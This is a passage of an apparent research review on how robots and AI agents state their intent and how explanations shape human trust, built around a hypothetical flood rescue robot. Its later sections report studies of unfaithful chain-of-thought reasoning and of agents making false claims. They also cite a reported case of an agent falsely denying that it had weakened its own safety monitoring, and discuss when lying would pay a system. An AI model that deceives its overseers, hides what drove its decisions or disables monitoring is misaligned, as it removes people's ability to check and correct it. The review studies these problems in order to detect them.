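| A signal on an approaching car | Its speed and distance | A few seconds | No change in crossing |
| A signal on a stationary car | Almost nothing until it moved | Several seconds | Fewer people crossed in front of it |

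The third column explains less than the second. None of these experiments varied the time people had with the same message, so the evidence about time is indirect. Participants in the recycling task turned away from the confidence scores when the table was cluttered, which suggests they didn't have enough attention to spare. Chen and colleagues advise omitting the reasons when an operator is short of time, but that advice was still untested when Bhaskara wrote her review.

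Displays that announce a car will yield look like an exception, since pedestrians can see a car slow down. They may work because the announcement appears a second or two before the braking is obvious.

An explanation like this is easy to fit to known results. To test it properly, researchers could stage searches in which a robot leaves its route for a reason its partner can see, such as a fallen tree on her camera feed, or for one she can't, such as a heat reading. They could send her the same kind of message two or ten seconds before she has to decide whether to stop the robot, or send none, and ask her to predict what the robot will do next. If the explanation is right, the message should improve her predictions most when the reason is hidden and she has ten seconds.

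The flood robot's partner would usually be in the hidden condition, because her map shows neither the heat signature nor the debris on the road. A message should therefore help her more than it helps a pedestrian who can watch a car brake. But she has only a few seconds to decide, so she may not be able to read past the first line.

### From short tasks to field operations

These experiments are better evidence of which kinds of message are worth trying in the field than of how much those messages would help. In the experiment with the robot arm, for example, the researchers chose each person's goal, so they always knew whether the robot had guessed it correctly. A rescuer's goal may be vague or may change during a search. Participants also practised with every display before the study began, and the whole session took about 75 minutes, which was too short to show whether people would learn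 to ignore the tablet over weeks of use.

The Autonomous Squad Member study is the closest to the flood robot case, because people had to understand why a robot had reacted to something on its route. But they could only watch the robot, not stop it, and they answered questions while the simulation was paused. A person in a truck would have to read the message, decide what to do and act while the robot kept moving.

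The Army aviators had flown nearly 2,600 hours on average, so the results are more likely to apply to people who are used to dividing their attention. But Vogl and colleagues tested them on a desktop simulator with an assistant that was new to them, so the results may not apply in a cockpit.

In *On face value*, Large, Harvey and colleagues studied how pedestrians responded to a seemingly driverless car on real roads. They disguised its human driver, gave the car displays of its behaviour, awareness and intention, and recorded the responses of 520 pedestrians on video. Video can show whether people crossed, but not what they expected the car to do, and the team collected only 64 survey responses.

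Messages may also work differently when only some machines send them. In *Neuroergonomic evaluation of risk warning eHMI penetration rates*, pedestrians had lower situation awareness and a higher mental workload when only some driverless cars carried warning displays than when all did. They also crossed less often in front of the cars with displays. Rescue teams could face a similar problem if they bought robots from several manufacturers. A rescuer who has learned that one robot always announces a change of route may take another robot's silence to mean that it is keeping to its route, when it has no way to announce a change.

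## Does knowing a system's intent keep trust from falling?

The flood robot's partner may understand its message and still stop trusting it. In experiments, explanations protect trust best when a robot does something surprising but harmless. After a mistake, they tend to restore only part of the lost trust. If a robot explains that it put speed ahead of a person's safety, that person may doubt its goodwill even more than before.

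### Intent stated in advance

Lyons, who proposed the models of what a robot should convey about itself and its user, has also tested whether stated intent affects trust. In *Trusting Autonomous Security Robots* (2021), he and his colleagues showed 320 people a video of a robot guarding an entrance. The robot let in visitors whose credentials it could verify and told the others to return to a checkpoint. It also used a nonlethal weapon on one of the three visitors, who was working with the researchers. The team varied the robot's reliability and which of four social intents it had.

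Reliability affected both how trustworthy people judged the robot to be and how much they trusted it, that is, how willing they were to be vulnerable to it. The team reports an effect of stated intent only on judged trustworthiness. According to *Human–Autonomy Teaming*, an overview of the field, people rated the robot higher for benevolence and integrity when its stated intent involved self-sacrifice. It makes sense that this did not clearly affect trust in an armed guard, because a visitor can believe that a robot means well and still not want to stand in front of it if it sometimes misjudges people.

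Lyons, Jessup and Vo (2024), in *The Role of Decision Authority and Stated Social Intent*, did find that people trusted a security robot more when the researchers described its intent as benevolent than when they described it as self-protective. The study recruited 340 people through Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small tasks, and varied the robot's stated intent and its authority to make decisions. The comparison can't show how much the benevolent description raised trust and how much the self-protective one lowered it.

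The results also suggested that intent may matter most when a robot can choose how to act on it. *Responsible (use of) AI* gives the example of a rescue robot that tells a victim it wants to help and then drives past because it has no authority to leave its programmed route. The victim would probably have thought better of the robot if it had said nothing. The flood robot has this authority, so its partner has good reason to care about its intent.

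The people in these two studies never had to work with the robot, so they risked nothing by calling it trustworthy. *Impact of Explanation on Trust of a Novel Mobile Robot* (Rosenthal and Carter, 2020) measured what people did around a real one. Sixty people played the video game Snake while a small robot drove across three picture maps, spending about a minute on each. They had to press a button if the robot entered certain squares, such as comets on a map of space. Half of them learned beforehand that the robot was programmed to avoid those squares. Rosenthal and Carter reasoned that people who trusted the robot would watch it less and play better.

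In the first two runs, people who had heard the explanation kept up their game better around the time of the robot's errors. By the third run, the explanation no longer made a significant difference. Rosenthal and Carter think everyone had learned by then how the robot behaved. There is another possibility. Each person saw one run without an error and two with one, so by the third run everybody had watched a robot enter squares it was supposed to avoid. The explanation may have stopped working because it had turned out to be unreliable. (The researchers used coloured tape to make one robot look like three, which should have limited this effect but may not have removed it.)

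The questionnaires showed no difference in trust between runs with and without errors, although people played more slowly when the robot made an error. Ratings can therefore miss changes that show up in behaviour, and most of the evidence on stated intent consists of ratings.

### Displayed reasoning and a robot's record

People also judge a robot by its record. The U.S. Army's *When it comes to robots, reliability may matter more than reasoning* reports research in which people lost confidence in a robot after it made a mistake, even when it explained its reasoning. This is sensible, because good reasoning is of little use if the robot keeps getting the wrong answer.

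Research on trust in general has found a similar pattern. *Agent-Based Simulation of Trust Development in Human-Robot Teams* (2026) cites a meta-analysis in which trust had a correlation of 0.60 with a robot's reliability and 0.45 with its transparency. Reliability therefore accounts for about 36% of the variation in trust, and transparency for about 20%. The transparency figure is less precise than it looks, because warmth and communication have exactly the same correlation and margin of error, which suggests that a single estimate was used for the whole group of features.

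If the flood robot had already gone to the river five times and found nobody, its partner could fully understand its purpose and still want it to finish searching the houses.

### A robot that leaves its planned route

Leaving the planned route is different, because the robot may have done nothing wrong. In *Explanations and trust* (2023), Lyons, Hamdan and Vo showed 148 people online videos of a search and rescue robot that first followed its planned path and later left it. After each search, the robot and its human teammate debriefed, and the researchers compared four kinds of explanation for the change of path.

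Trust fell after the robot left its path, and so did ratings of its ability, benevolence and integrity. People also held the robot more responsible and the human less. The explanations that best limited the fall in trust gave the reason the robot had left its path and highlighted its awareness of its surroundings. This makes the result harder to interpret, because a robot that explains what it noticed both gives a reason and shows that its sensors work, and either could have reassured people.

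The explanations in this study came after the search, so they were attempts to repair trust. In *The Journey or the Destination*, Kox, van den Boogaard and colleagues (2024) tested an explanation given as the robot turned. Their experiment is the closest to the flood robot's situation.

Eighty-two people, mostly students, followed a four-legged robot through a simulated military mission. They had to reach a drop zone in time to collect supplies from a helicopter, and were told to keep strictly to the planned route, which crossed a river by a bridge. The robot followed this route on a training run, but on the mission itself it turned off early, before anyone could see the river. It did so silently for half of the participants. The others heard a computerised voice announce that the robot had detected a faster route because the river had dried up. This group had also heard routine updates throughout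 the training run and the mission.

Trust stayed level among people who heard the explanation and fell among those who didn't. Just after the turn, the gap between the groups was 1.2 points on a seven-point scale. The spoken explanation did not increase people's reported workload or make them worse at their other task, counting barrels that might contain bombs.

The silent robot said nothing at all, so some of this benefit could come from hearing a voice rather than the reason it gave. Kox and colleagues point out that routine updates made no difference to trust on the training run, so people probably don't simply prefer a robot that talks. But any calm announcement during a surprise might have helped, even just "turning right". A third group that heard only those words would have tested this.

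The mission then either succeeded or failed. In the failed version, the riverbed hadn't fully dried and had turned to quicksand, so the team missed the helicopter. The outcome affected trust more than the explanation had. At the end, people whose mission had succeeded trusted the robot 1.6 points more than those whose mission had failed, while the gap between explanation and silence had shrunk to 0.8. Trust in a silent robot that succeeded didn't differ significantly from trust in a robot that explained itself but failed.

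Trust fell about as much with the explanation as without it, although the researchers had expected the explanation to limit the loss. One reason may be that the explanation was wrong. The robot had said the river was dry, and then the team ran into quicksand. The experiment didn't test how people would respond if the robot gave a true reason and failed through bad luck. With only about 20 people in each group, it could also have missed a moderate effect.

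Ratings of the robot's benevolence hardly changed after the turn or the explanation, probably because nothing in the mission made people wonder whether the robot was on their side. They seem to have wondered instead whether it knew what it was doing, and the one-sentence explanation about a dry river was enough to answer that question.

A much looser comparison in *REX* (2024) fits this account. People trusted a robot more when it acted on its own to fix a problem and explained itself than when it did nothing. The group that got no explanation also got no repair, so the trust ratings can't separate the effect of the explanation from that of the repair. But one participant commented that the explanation had made clear that the robot's action was intentional and thought through. Without the explanation, the same action could have looked like a malfunction.

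### An explosion explained two ways

In the next experiment, the robot's action did expose people to danger. In *Trust Violations due to Error or Choice* (Kox, Hennekens and colleagues, 2025), 44 students scouted for enemy troops in a computer game, following a partner who was supposed to detect explosives. The partner looked like a soldier to half of the students and like a four-legged robot to the others. An experimenter in the next room controlled both, but students with the robot believed that it was operating by itself, so the results reflect how people respond to what they take to be a robot's decision.

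Each student went on two missions of about 12 minutes. Partway through each one, an explosion went off a few metres ahead. It did no damage, but it came as a shock. A little later, the partner explained what had happened. On one mission it admitted that it had given bad advice because its sensor was too weak to detect the explosive. On the other, it explained that it had advised the quickest route because the team was losing time. Both times, it acknowledged that it had exposed the student to danger. The students rated the partner on a five-point scale before the explosion, after the explosion and after the explanation:

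| Explanation and rating | Before the explosion | After the explosion | After the explanation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Error: ability | 4.0 | 2.4 | 3.0 |
| Error: benevolence | 3.8 | 3.1 | 3.8 |
| Error: integrity | 3.9 | 3.0 | 3.8 |
| Choice: ability | 4.2 | 2.4 | 2.8 |
| Choice: benevolence | 4.0 | 3.2 | 2.7 |
| Choice: integrity | 4.1 | 3.1 | 3.2 |

(The figures combine the human and robot partners, whose ratings didn't differ significantly.)

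After the partner admitted an error, its benevolence and integrity ratings returned almost to where they had started. After it explained a choice, its ability rating rose somewhat, its integrity rating stayed low, and its benevolence rating fell further. The average of the three ratings was about 2.9 both before and after this explanation, so a study that measured only overall trust would have shown no effect.

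Kox and colleagues had expected perceived ability to recover less when the partner admitted to a weak sensor, but it recovered about as much as when the partner said it had chosen speed. Some students seem to have blamed the sensor and excused the partner, even when the partner was a robot and the sensor was part of it. The admission was also close to an apology, whereas the partner who chose speed gave its reasons without admitting fault. Some of the difference between the effects of the two explanations may therefore come from the apology, and a partner who expressed regret for its choice might have regained more trust.

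The instructions had told students to search as quickly and thoroughly as possible, so the partner's emphasis on speed served a goal they officially shared. The students and the partner differed on how much danger speed was worth. The researchers acknowledge that soldiers might have been more understanding, because their training can teach them to put the mission ahead of their own safety.

The lower ratings may have been accurate. The students had learned that their partner would risk their safety to save time, so they had reason to expect less protection from it. If so, the explanation improved trust calibration, although nobody measured how much trust the partner deserved. The students could not act on what they had learned, because they had to stay close to the partner throughout. The explanation also made no significant difference to whether they would take the partner on another mission.

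Sebo, Krishnamurthi and Scassellati, in *I Don’t Believe You*, found a similar pattern in how people behaved. Their 82 participants played a space shooting game against a small humanoid robot. Before the third round, the robot promised not to use a power-up that would freeze the player's ship, but then used it anyway. With some players it cried out that it had hit the wrong button, and with others it celebrated. After the round, it either apologised or denied having done anything.

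In the next round, the players got a power-up that they could use either to freeze the robot's ship or to blast all the asteroids. Blasting the asteroids earned them about 90 points on average, compared with 58 for freezing the ship. Even so, players were significantly more likely to take revenge by freezing the ship if the robot had celebrated, or if it had denied what it did. The robot had broken the same promise in every case, so what it revealed about its intent changed how people treated it.

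### A robot that declines to help

A robot can put another task ahead of its partner's request and still regain the partner's trust. In *When Robots Say No* (Webb, Huang and colleagues, 2025), 38 people played a computer game, lasting about 20 minutes, in which they fought fires in a building with a robot teammate. They needed the robot's help with half of the fires, but midway through the game it refused to come. One group saw only the message "I'm busy," while the other learned that the robot first had to help someone evacuate. For both groups, the robot returned after 30 seconds and the rest of the game was the same.

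Players rated their trust from 1 to 10 at intervals during the game:

| Group | Before the refusal | Just after it | End of the game |
|---|---|---|---|
| "I'm busy" | 8.11 | 4.26 | 6.21 |
| Reason given | 7.95 | 4.74 | 7.89 |

The players received the explanation along with the refusal, but it did little to prevent the initial drop in trust. It helped later, as they kept working with the robot. Webb and colleagues suggest that people react emotionally to being turned down and only afterwards consider the reason. This matters for the flood robot because its partner decides whether to press the stop button in the first few seconds after a refusal.

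A longer questionnaire, given before and after the game, gives less clear evidence that the explanation helped. Scores fell almost as much with the explanation (5.79 points) as without it (6.35). Only the drop without the explanation was statistically significant, but that doesn't show that the two drops differed. On separate questions about the robot's integrity and teamwork, ratings rose in the group that got the explanation and fell in the other. "I'm busy" also sounds curt in a burning building, so some of the difference between the groups may be due to the rude wording.

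### Apologies, promises and denials

Much of the research on trust repair concerns how robots can regain trust after a failure. *Modeling Trust Dynamics in Robot-Assisted Delivery* (Mangalindan, Kandikonda and colleagues, 2025) compared four kinds of message. Participants spent about an hour in a simulated hospital, where they did a counting task while managing a robot that delivered medicine. On each of 60 trials, they could let the robot make the delivery by itself or steer it by hand. The robot's own deliveries succeeded 75% of the time. After a failure, it gave a short explanation (it had mixed up the room numbers), a longer one that also described how the problem was being fixed, an apology with a promise, or a denial that blamed something else.

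From people's choices, the researchers estimated whether trust was high or low and how each message changed it:

| Message after a failure | Chance that high trust stayed high | Chance that low trust became high |
|---|---|---|
| Denial | 88% | 0% |
| Short explanation | 83% | 0% |
| Long explanation | 74% | 10% |
| Apology and promise | 67% | 4% |

A successful delivery did more for trust than any of these messages. It always kept high trust high and had a 21% chance of turning low trust into high trust.

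The ranking of the four messages is uncertain. The results come from 16 people, after the researchers excluded three who weren't taking the task seriously. Even if all 16 had used the robot on every trial, they would have seen only about 240 failures, or 60 for each message. Every group received a message, so the study can't show whether any of the four is better than silence. Each trial also introduced a robot with a new name, so the messages affected trust in the next robot of the fleet more than trust in the one that had failed.

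A bigger problem is that the scoring favoured manual delivery. A successful autonomous delivery earned 50 points, a failed one lost 100, and a manual delivery earned 30. Sending the robot autonomously was worth an average of 0.75 × 50 − 0.25 × 100 = 12.5 points, less than half as much as steering it. The robot would have needed to succeed about 87% of the time to match manual delivery. The scores leave out the effort of steering, but anyone trying to maximise points, as the instructions asked, should have trusted the robot less than the "best" messages encouraged them to.

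Mangalindan and colleagues advise against using denial when the robot really is at fault. Denial can also backfire, as it did in the space game, where players had just seen the robot freeze their ship and some had heard it celebrate. In the hospital, people couldn't check the robot's claim that the room information was incorrect or the patient wasn't there. Denial may work only while it is believable, which would explain both results. In *Would You Trust Me Now?* (2025), denial also made people more uncomfortable than an apology or compensation did, whether the robot had shown a lack of competence or of integrity.

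Apologies don't always repair trust, according to a meta-analysis by Connor Esterwood and Lionel Robert of 22 experiments that included a group without any repair, described in *Study finds robots struggle to repair broken human trust* (Hindi, 2025). The short review of repair research in *WSM-Aware HRI* (2026) reports that trust drops more sharply when a robot breaks a promise than after simpler attempts at repair. Compensation may work better than words. *A robot should compensate for its mistakes* (2025) found it the most effective of the repairs tested in an online experiment with a robot that repeatedly violated people's trust.

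### Errors, surprises and conflicting priorities

These results form a pattern when grouped by what each explanation reveals. Suppose the flood robot's partner sees it turn towards the river, and the robot then gives one of three reasons.

The first possible reason is that the robot has detected a heat signature. She was surprised, but nothing has gone wrong, and once she knows the reason she no longer has grounds to trust the robot less. The student whose robot took the dry riverbed was in the same position. An explanation can prevent a loss of trust here because the loss would have come from a misunderstanding.

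The second is that its navigation failed. This clears up any doubt about its goals, which is why trust in its benevolence and integrity recovered after the explosion. It also confirms that the robot makes mistakes. Her trust in its ability should stay lower until it has done better for a while, and the delivery robot's figures suggest that success restores this trust more effectively than words.

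The third is that its goal is to save its battery. If she thinks survivors matter more, her trust should fall, as the Bayesian account predicts.

The firefighting robot also had a priority that conflicted with the player's request, yet trust in it came back. The most likely explanation is that most people approve of saving someone from a burning building, even if they have to wait 30 seconds for help, while far fewer would approve of being led past explosives to save time. On this view, whether the person can accept the robot's reason matters more than whether the robot made a choice. Webb and colleagues describe a navigation experiment by Bai and Chen that is consistent with this. When a robot departed from a person's instructions, trust recovered best if the robot blamed outside circumstances and worst if it attributed the failure to its own integrity.

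The explosion and the refusal differ in other ways that could account for the results. The explosion seemed to put the student in danger, while the refusal only made the player wait briefly. Kox and colleagues also took just one rating after the explanation, whereas the firefighters had several more minutes to regain trust. If the students had kept rating their partner for another ten minutes, their ratings of its benevolence might have recovered too. None of these experiments compared an error, a harmless surprise and a conflicting priority while keeping the robot and the consequences the same. Evidence on priorities is also scarce because researchers began studying the subject late. Esterwood and Robert (2022) wrote that research on robots had still not explicitly examined violations of benevolence.

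The reason a system gives also has to be believable coming from a machine. In an experiment reported by Vonasch, a person or a robot offered people a cookie together with $2, and explained the offer by saying that they had already eaten cookies with friends. People found this explanation implausible from a robot. They suspected hidden risks or bad intentions, trusted the robot less and turned down the offer more often.

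In the experiment with the explosion, students learned their partner's priorities only after those priorities had put them in danger. Kox and colleagues suspect that some students felt deceived, and call for a study in which the partner discloses its priorities before the mission. Such a study would be the most direct test of whether stating a conflicting priority in advance protects trust. The nearest evidence so far comes from an earlier study by some of the same researchers, in which the agent said how confident it was in its advice, for example that it was 80% certain there was danger. People generally trusted the agent more when it did this, and their trust fell less when the advice turned out to be wrong.

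Such a study would have to measure how much people trust the system, as well as how far their trust falls. A student who knows from the start that her partner values speed above her safety may begin with a trust of 3 instead of 4. If her trust drops to 2.7 after the explosion, it has fallen much less than that of a student who went from 4 to 2.7, but both end with the same level of trust. Warning her early might still be worthwhile, because she could then refuse the mission or insist on a slower route.

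### Trust beyond the first hour

None of these experiments followed people for weeks. The hospital task took an hour, and the game with the explosives took 45 minutes, including the questionnaires. The drone teams at Arizona State University came back after a week or two, but that study didn't compare an agent that stated its intent with one that didn't.

The short experiments hint at what might happen later, as repeated failures seem to wear out people's patience. In *Impact of Robot Facial-Audio Expressions on Human Robot Trust Dynamics* (2025), 90% of people were willing to let a robot try again after one failure, but only 63% after two. The World Economic Forum (2023) describes an experiment by Esterwood and Robert in which a robot made three mistakes and tried to repair trust after each one. By the third, no strategy fully restored its trustworthiness. Webb and colleagues note that the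 mistakes may have come too close together for people to recover. Nobody knows whether the same limit would apply to a rescue robot that failed three times in a year, with dozens of good searches between failures.

Explanations could lose their effect over such a period, as the advance explanation did after two runs with the small robot on the picture maps, or they could become more useful. By the end of a season, the flood robot's partner would have heard its reasons for perhaps twenty turns and seen what it found each time. If there really was a person by the river most of those times, she could judge the next message by that record, which no participant in a one-hour experiment can do. To find out which happens, researchers could give some rescue teams a robot that explains its turns and others one that doesn't, let them train together for a few months, and record how often each team presses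 the stop button and how much trust it reports.

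## When does a statement of intent mislead?

Over a season, the flood robot's partner can learn how far to believe its messages, but early on she has little to judge them by. The robot might report a person by the river when its sensor has picked up a warm generator. It might say it turned because of a heat signature when it turned because its battery was low. Or it might give the right reason while she is busy with the boat. If the robot honestly states a priority she dislikes, that also lowers her trust, but it doesn't mislead her.

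### Plausible plans with hidden faults

Software agents built on large language models often show a plan before they act. *Plan-Then-Execute* (He, Demartini and Gadiraju, 2025) tested whether people trust such plans when they should. In a simulation, 248 people used an agent built on GPT-3.5 for six everyday tasks. The agent wrote a numbered plan and then turned each main step into one action. Some participants could edit the plan, some could correct the agent's actions, some could do both, and 63 could do neither. Every participant said whether they trusted the plan to produce a correct result.

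Among the 63 who couldn't intervene, trust had little to do with how well the plan worked:

| Task | Rating of the plan (1 to 5) | People who trusted it | Correct results |
|---|---|---|---|
| Make two currency exchanges | 2 | 89% | 0% |
| Pay a credit card bill | 3 | 79% | 78% |
| Book a television repair | 3 | 90% | 44% |
| Set and change an alarm | 5 | 94% | 95% |
| Book return flights | 5 | 87% | 98% |
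| Plan a trip to Japan | 5 | 81% | 6% |

(The original table gives the share of people whose trust matched the plan's rating. The third column here converts that into the share who trusted the plan.)

The currency task is the clearest case of overtrust. The plan put both exchanges into one step, so the agent made only one. He et al. think people trusted the faulty plans because they were clearly laid out and covered most of the task. One participant who could edit the plans mostly left them alone because "they looked fine".

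The other tasks show a weakness in the study's measure of calibration, which compares trust with the plan's rating. By this measure, anyone who trusted the credit card plan was badly calibrated, even though it produced the right result 78% of the time. The measure also treats trust in the Japan plan as well calibrated, but the agent usually then chose an itinerary that broke the instructions. Across all the groups, about a third of 717 high-quality plans ended in a wrong result. A person can therefore understand a good plan correctly and still be wrong about what the agent will do.

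Letting people edit the plans did not make their trust more accurate. Editing raised success on the currency task from 0% to only 10–13%, made the three good plans slightly worse on average, and took more mental effort.

GPT-3.5 is several generations old, and current agents would avoid many of these faults. The faults that remain will probably be rarer and harder to spot. Claude Code's users show that people don't accept every plan in real use. But a user can check a plan for her own software more easily than the flood robot's partner can check a reading from the robot's heat sensor.

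### Displays that replace looking

A display on a driverless car can mislead pedestrians even when it is accurate. "Stopping for you" may correctly report the car's planned action but leave out that the road is icy or that a car in the next lane isn't stopping.

Suppose, using invented numbers, that a car's announcement that it will stop is wrong at one crossing in 1,000, and that a pedestrian who also watches the car's speed notices 95% of these failures. She would step in front of a moving car once in 20,000 crossings. If months of correct announcements lead her to check the speed only half the time, this rises to about once in 1,900. A more reliable display fails less often, but it also gives her less reason to keep checking.

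Early crossing can indicate either overtrust or understanding. To distinguish them, researchers need simulator trials in which the display announces a stop but the car keeps going. The share of people who start to cross would measure overtrust directly.

*Toward Trustworthy Physical AI for Human Interaction* (Pagliarani, Stölzle and colleagues, 2026) argues that a robot should show its goal mainly through its motion. People should be able to understand the motion without messages, which should only add to it. By this principle, a car stopping for a pedestrian should brake early and visibly, and use its display to confirm that it is stopping. The pedestrian could then notice if the display didn't match the car's motion. The paper proposes this as a design framework and does not test it in an experiment.

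### Stating limits and uncertainty

One fairly well-tested remedy for honest mistakes is to have the system state how sure it is. In Mercado's experiment with uncrewed vehicles, statements of uncertainty helped people reject bad advice. Statements of confidence also helped people decide when to ignore the robot with the faulty camera.

A confidence figure helps only if it is accurate. Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues (2026), in *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability*, score an agent's calibration as

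calibration = 1 − Σ (n_b / N) × |ȳ_b − c̄_b|

The score is calculated from the agent's N tasks, grouped by stated confidence. In group b, n_b is the number of tasks, c̄_b is the average confidence and ȳ_b is the share of tasks that succeeded. Suppose the flood robot makes 100 turns. Before 50 of them it states an 80% chance of finding someone, and it finds someone 30 times. Before the other 50 it states a 40% chance, and it finds someone 20 times. The gap between c̄_b and ȳ_b is 0.20 in the first group and 0 in the second. The average gap is 0.10, so the score is 1 − 0.10 = 0.90.

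A robot that states 50% confidence before every turn and is right half the time scores a perfect 1, but its partner learns nothing about which turns to stop. Rabanser and colleagues therefore also measure how often the agent was more confident in a task that succeeded than in one that failed. They evaluated 15 models on two benchmarks and found that recent gains in ability had brought only small gains in reliability.

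A percentage also can't account for possibilities that the robot's software doesn't consider. If the software has no category for warm machinery, it may report 90% confidence that a generator is a person. A plain statement of the limit, such as "cannot tell people from warm engines", would help more, and the partner could learn it before the search. But such extra detail can backfire. In the convoy experiment by Wright and colleagues, adding the age of a report cancelled the benefit of giving a reason.

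### Reasons that did not drive the behaviour

Many language models write out their reasoning, known as a chain of thought, before they answer. If an autonomous system explains itself this way, its partner may assume the text describes what caused its behaviour. That description can be false even without any intent to deceive.

To test whether a model's written reasoning reveals what influenced its answer, researchers plant a hint in the prompt. If the hint changes the answer, they check whether the reasoning mentions it. *Chain-of-Thought Is Not Explainability* (2026) describes an early example by Turpin and colleagues, who reordered the options in a prompt's example questions so that the correct one was always in the same position. On new questions, GPT-3.5 and Claude 1.0 often picked that position even when it was wrong. Their explanations never mentioned the pattern and instead gave detailed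 arguments for the wrong answers.

Newer models do better, but their results vary widely. In 2025, Chen and colleagues at Anthropic found that when a hint changed a model's answer, Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned the hint only 25% of the time and DeepSeek-R1 39% of the time. *Lie to Me* (Young, 2026) repeated the test on 12 models that anyone can download, using 498 questions and six kinds of hint, and found rates from 39.7% to 89.9%. Models mentioned a hint least often, 35.5% of the time, when it encouraged them to stay consistent with an earlier answer. Three ways of classifying the same responses gave overall rates up to 12.9 percentage points apart.

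A robot's partner would usually see only its final message, which may leave out even more than its reasoning does. Young (2026), in *Why Models Know But Don't Say*, compared the reasoning with the visible answer in 10,506 cases where a model had followed a misleading hint. Words related to the hint appeared in the reasoning but not the answer in 55.4% of cases, in both in 32.4%, and in neither in 11.8%. The 55.4% figure may be too high, because the keywords include "source", "pattern" and "consistent", which also appear in ordinary reasoning, and the reasoning is usually much longer than the answer.

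Asking about specific influences seems to help. In *Can We Trust AI Explanations?* (2026), models mentioned a planted hint in 20.7% of trials without prompting, in 21.8% in a condition labelled "monitoring", and in every trial when the instructions explicitly called for it. These rates cover all trials, including those where the hint may not have affected the answer, so they aren't comparable with Young's. A designer could require the flood robot to report its battery level with every turn and state whether it affected the decision, but this works only for influences the designer thinks of in advance.

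Baker and colleagues, whose argument Young summarises, point out that written reasoning can still help people detect unsafe behaviour even when it is not an exact record of the computation. An announced decision might deserve more trust than other parts of a statement. In a poker experiment reported in *Doing What They Say, Not What They Reason* (Wang, 2026), language models estimated their chances, restated a betting rule, announced a decision and then acted. Where the action and the announced decision could be compared, they conflicted less than 2% of the time.

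The announced decision followed less reliably from the stated rule. In 13.9% of decisions, Claude Haiku 4.5 announced a decision that its rule and estimates did not support, nearly always because it was too cautious. Telling it to apply the rule mechanically cut this to 6.8%. If the flood robot behaved similarly, its partner could rely more on "turning towards the river now" than on "I always leave my route when a person is probably in danger".

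### When a costless message is credible

Nothing suggests that the models in those experiments were trying to mislead anyone. *Trilemma* (2026) gave language-model agents a motive to mislead. They acted for employees in a simulated workplace, and could claim a particular task only by misleading colleagues, revealing a confidential reason or declining to explain. Of 100 agents, 28 made false claims and 38 misdirected their colleagues. One wrote that it had already sent its reason to someone, but it hadn't. Reminding agents that everything they posted would go out as the employee's own word made no measurable difference. The researchers built this conflict into the task, so the figures don't measure how often agents deceive people in ordinary work. In October 2026, OpenAI disclosed that one of its agents had falsely denied weakening the company's safety monitoring, according to ABC News' *OpenAI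 says its AI agents disabled their own monitoring* (2026).

Signalling theory, which economists and biologists use to study communication between parties with different interests, explains when a listener should believe a message. The flood robot can send "route blocked" as easily when it is false as when it is true. Suppose the robot prioritises its battery, and its partner will stop it if she finds out. It benefits from sending "route blocked", and so does a robot whose route really is blocked. If the partner knows that both would send the message, she can't use it to tell them apart.

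The message is credible if the robot and its partner want the same outcome, because misleading her would lead to a decision that is worse for both. If their interests only partly align, only vague messages are credible. A robot that gives slightly more weight to saving its battery than she does will exaggerate how low the battery is, so she can't trust "22% left". She may still be able to trust "low" or "fine", because calling a full battery low would end a search that is worth continuing even by the robot's priorities.

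If their interests conflict, false messages have to carry a risk. Suppose a false message gains the robot g, and its partner discovers it with probability d and imposes a penalty L. Lying pays only if

g > d × L

Suppose an autonomous system gains 10 by sending a person a false message about what it intends to do. If she discovers one in five false messages, the penalty for a discovered one must be above 50 to deter the system. If she discovers half of them, a penalty above 20 is enough.

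In the earlier example, the partner expected a robot with a conflicting priority to send "route blocked" 60% of the time. If the threat of a penalty cut this to 5%, she would put the probability that the robot had a good reason at 0.79 after receiving the message, instead of 0.67. Nearly all her remaining doubt would be about whether the robot was faulty, because a penalty can't prevent false messages caused by a broken sensor.

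It is less obvious how to penalise a machine. A manufacturer can lose a contract, and developers can train a model to avoid giving false reasons. But training can also make false reasons more likely, particularly if it rewards only results or, worse, the partner's trust. Chen and colleagues found that models that had learned in training to exploit hints for a reward mentioned the hints less than 2% of the time.

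### Checking statements against behaviour

A false reason can be penalised only if it is detected, and one way to detect it is to change the supposed cause and see whether the behaviour changes. Karvonen, Ong and colleagues (2026), in *Would this change your answer?*, automated this test for language models. In one case, Gemma-3-27B misdescribed the range of a computer function in 26 of 30 responses. The names of the function's inputs, "max" and "min", may have caused the error. When the researchers' system renamed them "a" and "b", the error appeared in 1 of 30 responses.

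Testers could do the same with the flood robot by replaying its sensor data with the heat signature removed. If the robot still turned, its stated reason would be false or at least incomplete. They could then replay the data with the battery level set to full to see if that stopped the turn.

Karvonen and colleagues also looked for ways to predict such results without running the tests. Three tools that read a model's internal activity did not improve another AI system's predictions. Training models to predict how changes to a prompt would affect their own behaviour helped, including on a kind of test they had not been trained on. Training them to write better open-ended explanations gave mixed results. These checks did not involve human partners, so they don't show whether a robot's record of passing them would help people calibrate their trust in it.

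Having a model review its own reasoning looks less promising. *Chain-of-Thought Reasoning In The Wild Is Not Always Faithful* (2025) reports that Claude 3.7 Sonnet, reviewing its answers in a separate session, flagged all 13 in which people had confirmed an illogical shortcut. But it also flagged 40 of the other 56, so a flag alone was weak evidence of a shortcut.

### Messages nobody has time to read

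A true message can't help a partner who never reads it. Suppose the flood robot sends an update every 30 seconds and she needs five seconds to read each one. She would spend ten minutes of every hour reading. With six robots, she would spend the whole hour reading and have no time to direct the boat. People use autonomous systems to get more done in the time they have, and reading every update would use up the time the robots were supposed to save her. Some participants who used the planning agent had a similar complaint. One called its plans "far, far too detailed", according to He and colleagues.

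Displaced transparency, a proposal from human factors research, would move much of the explaining to quieter times before and after a mission. Before the mission, the human partner and the robot might agree that the robot will spend the first hour travelling to a flooded district and the second hour searching there. If it has found someone by then, it will stay with them for an hour. Otherwise, it will return.

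Forty-five minutes in, she knows without any message that the robot should still be travelling, why, and what it will do next. If it later reports only that it is staying, she can work out that it has found someone. If this surprises her because she missed an earlier report, she can ask why it is staying, and the robot can tell her the one fact she lacks.

Training can cover what changes slowly, such as how well the heat sensor works near water, and a review after the search can cover the robot's reasons for each turn. The review comes too late to affect that search, but it lets the partner learn how the robot tends to decide and correct its priorities before the next search.

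Researchers have tested parts of this approach. In a meta-analysis of 46 samples with 2,136 people, Tannenbaum and Cerasoli found that debriefs improved effectiveness by about 25% on average compared with control groups. This supports using reviews to improve teamwork, but it doesn't show that a review with a robot would have the same effect. In Rosenthal and Carter's experiment with a small robot, the advance explanation clearly helped only at first. The full proposal included predictions, such as that planning together would help people anticipate a teammate even in unforeseen situations, but no experiment to test them.

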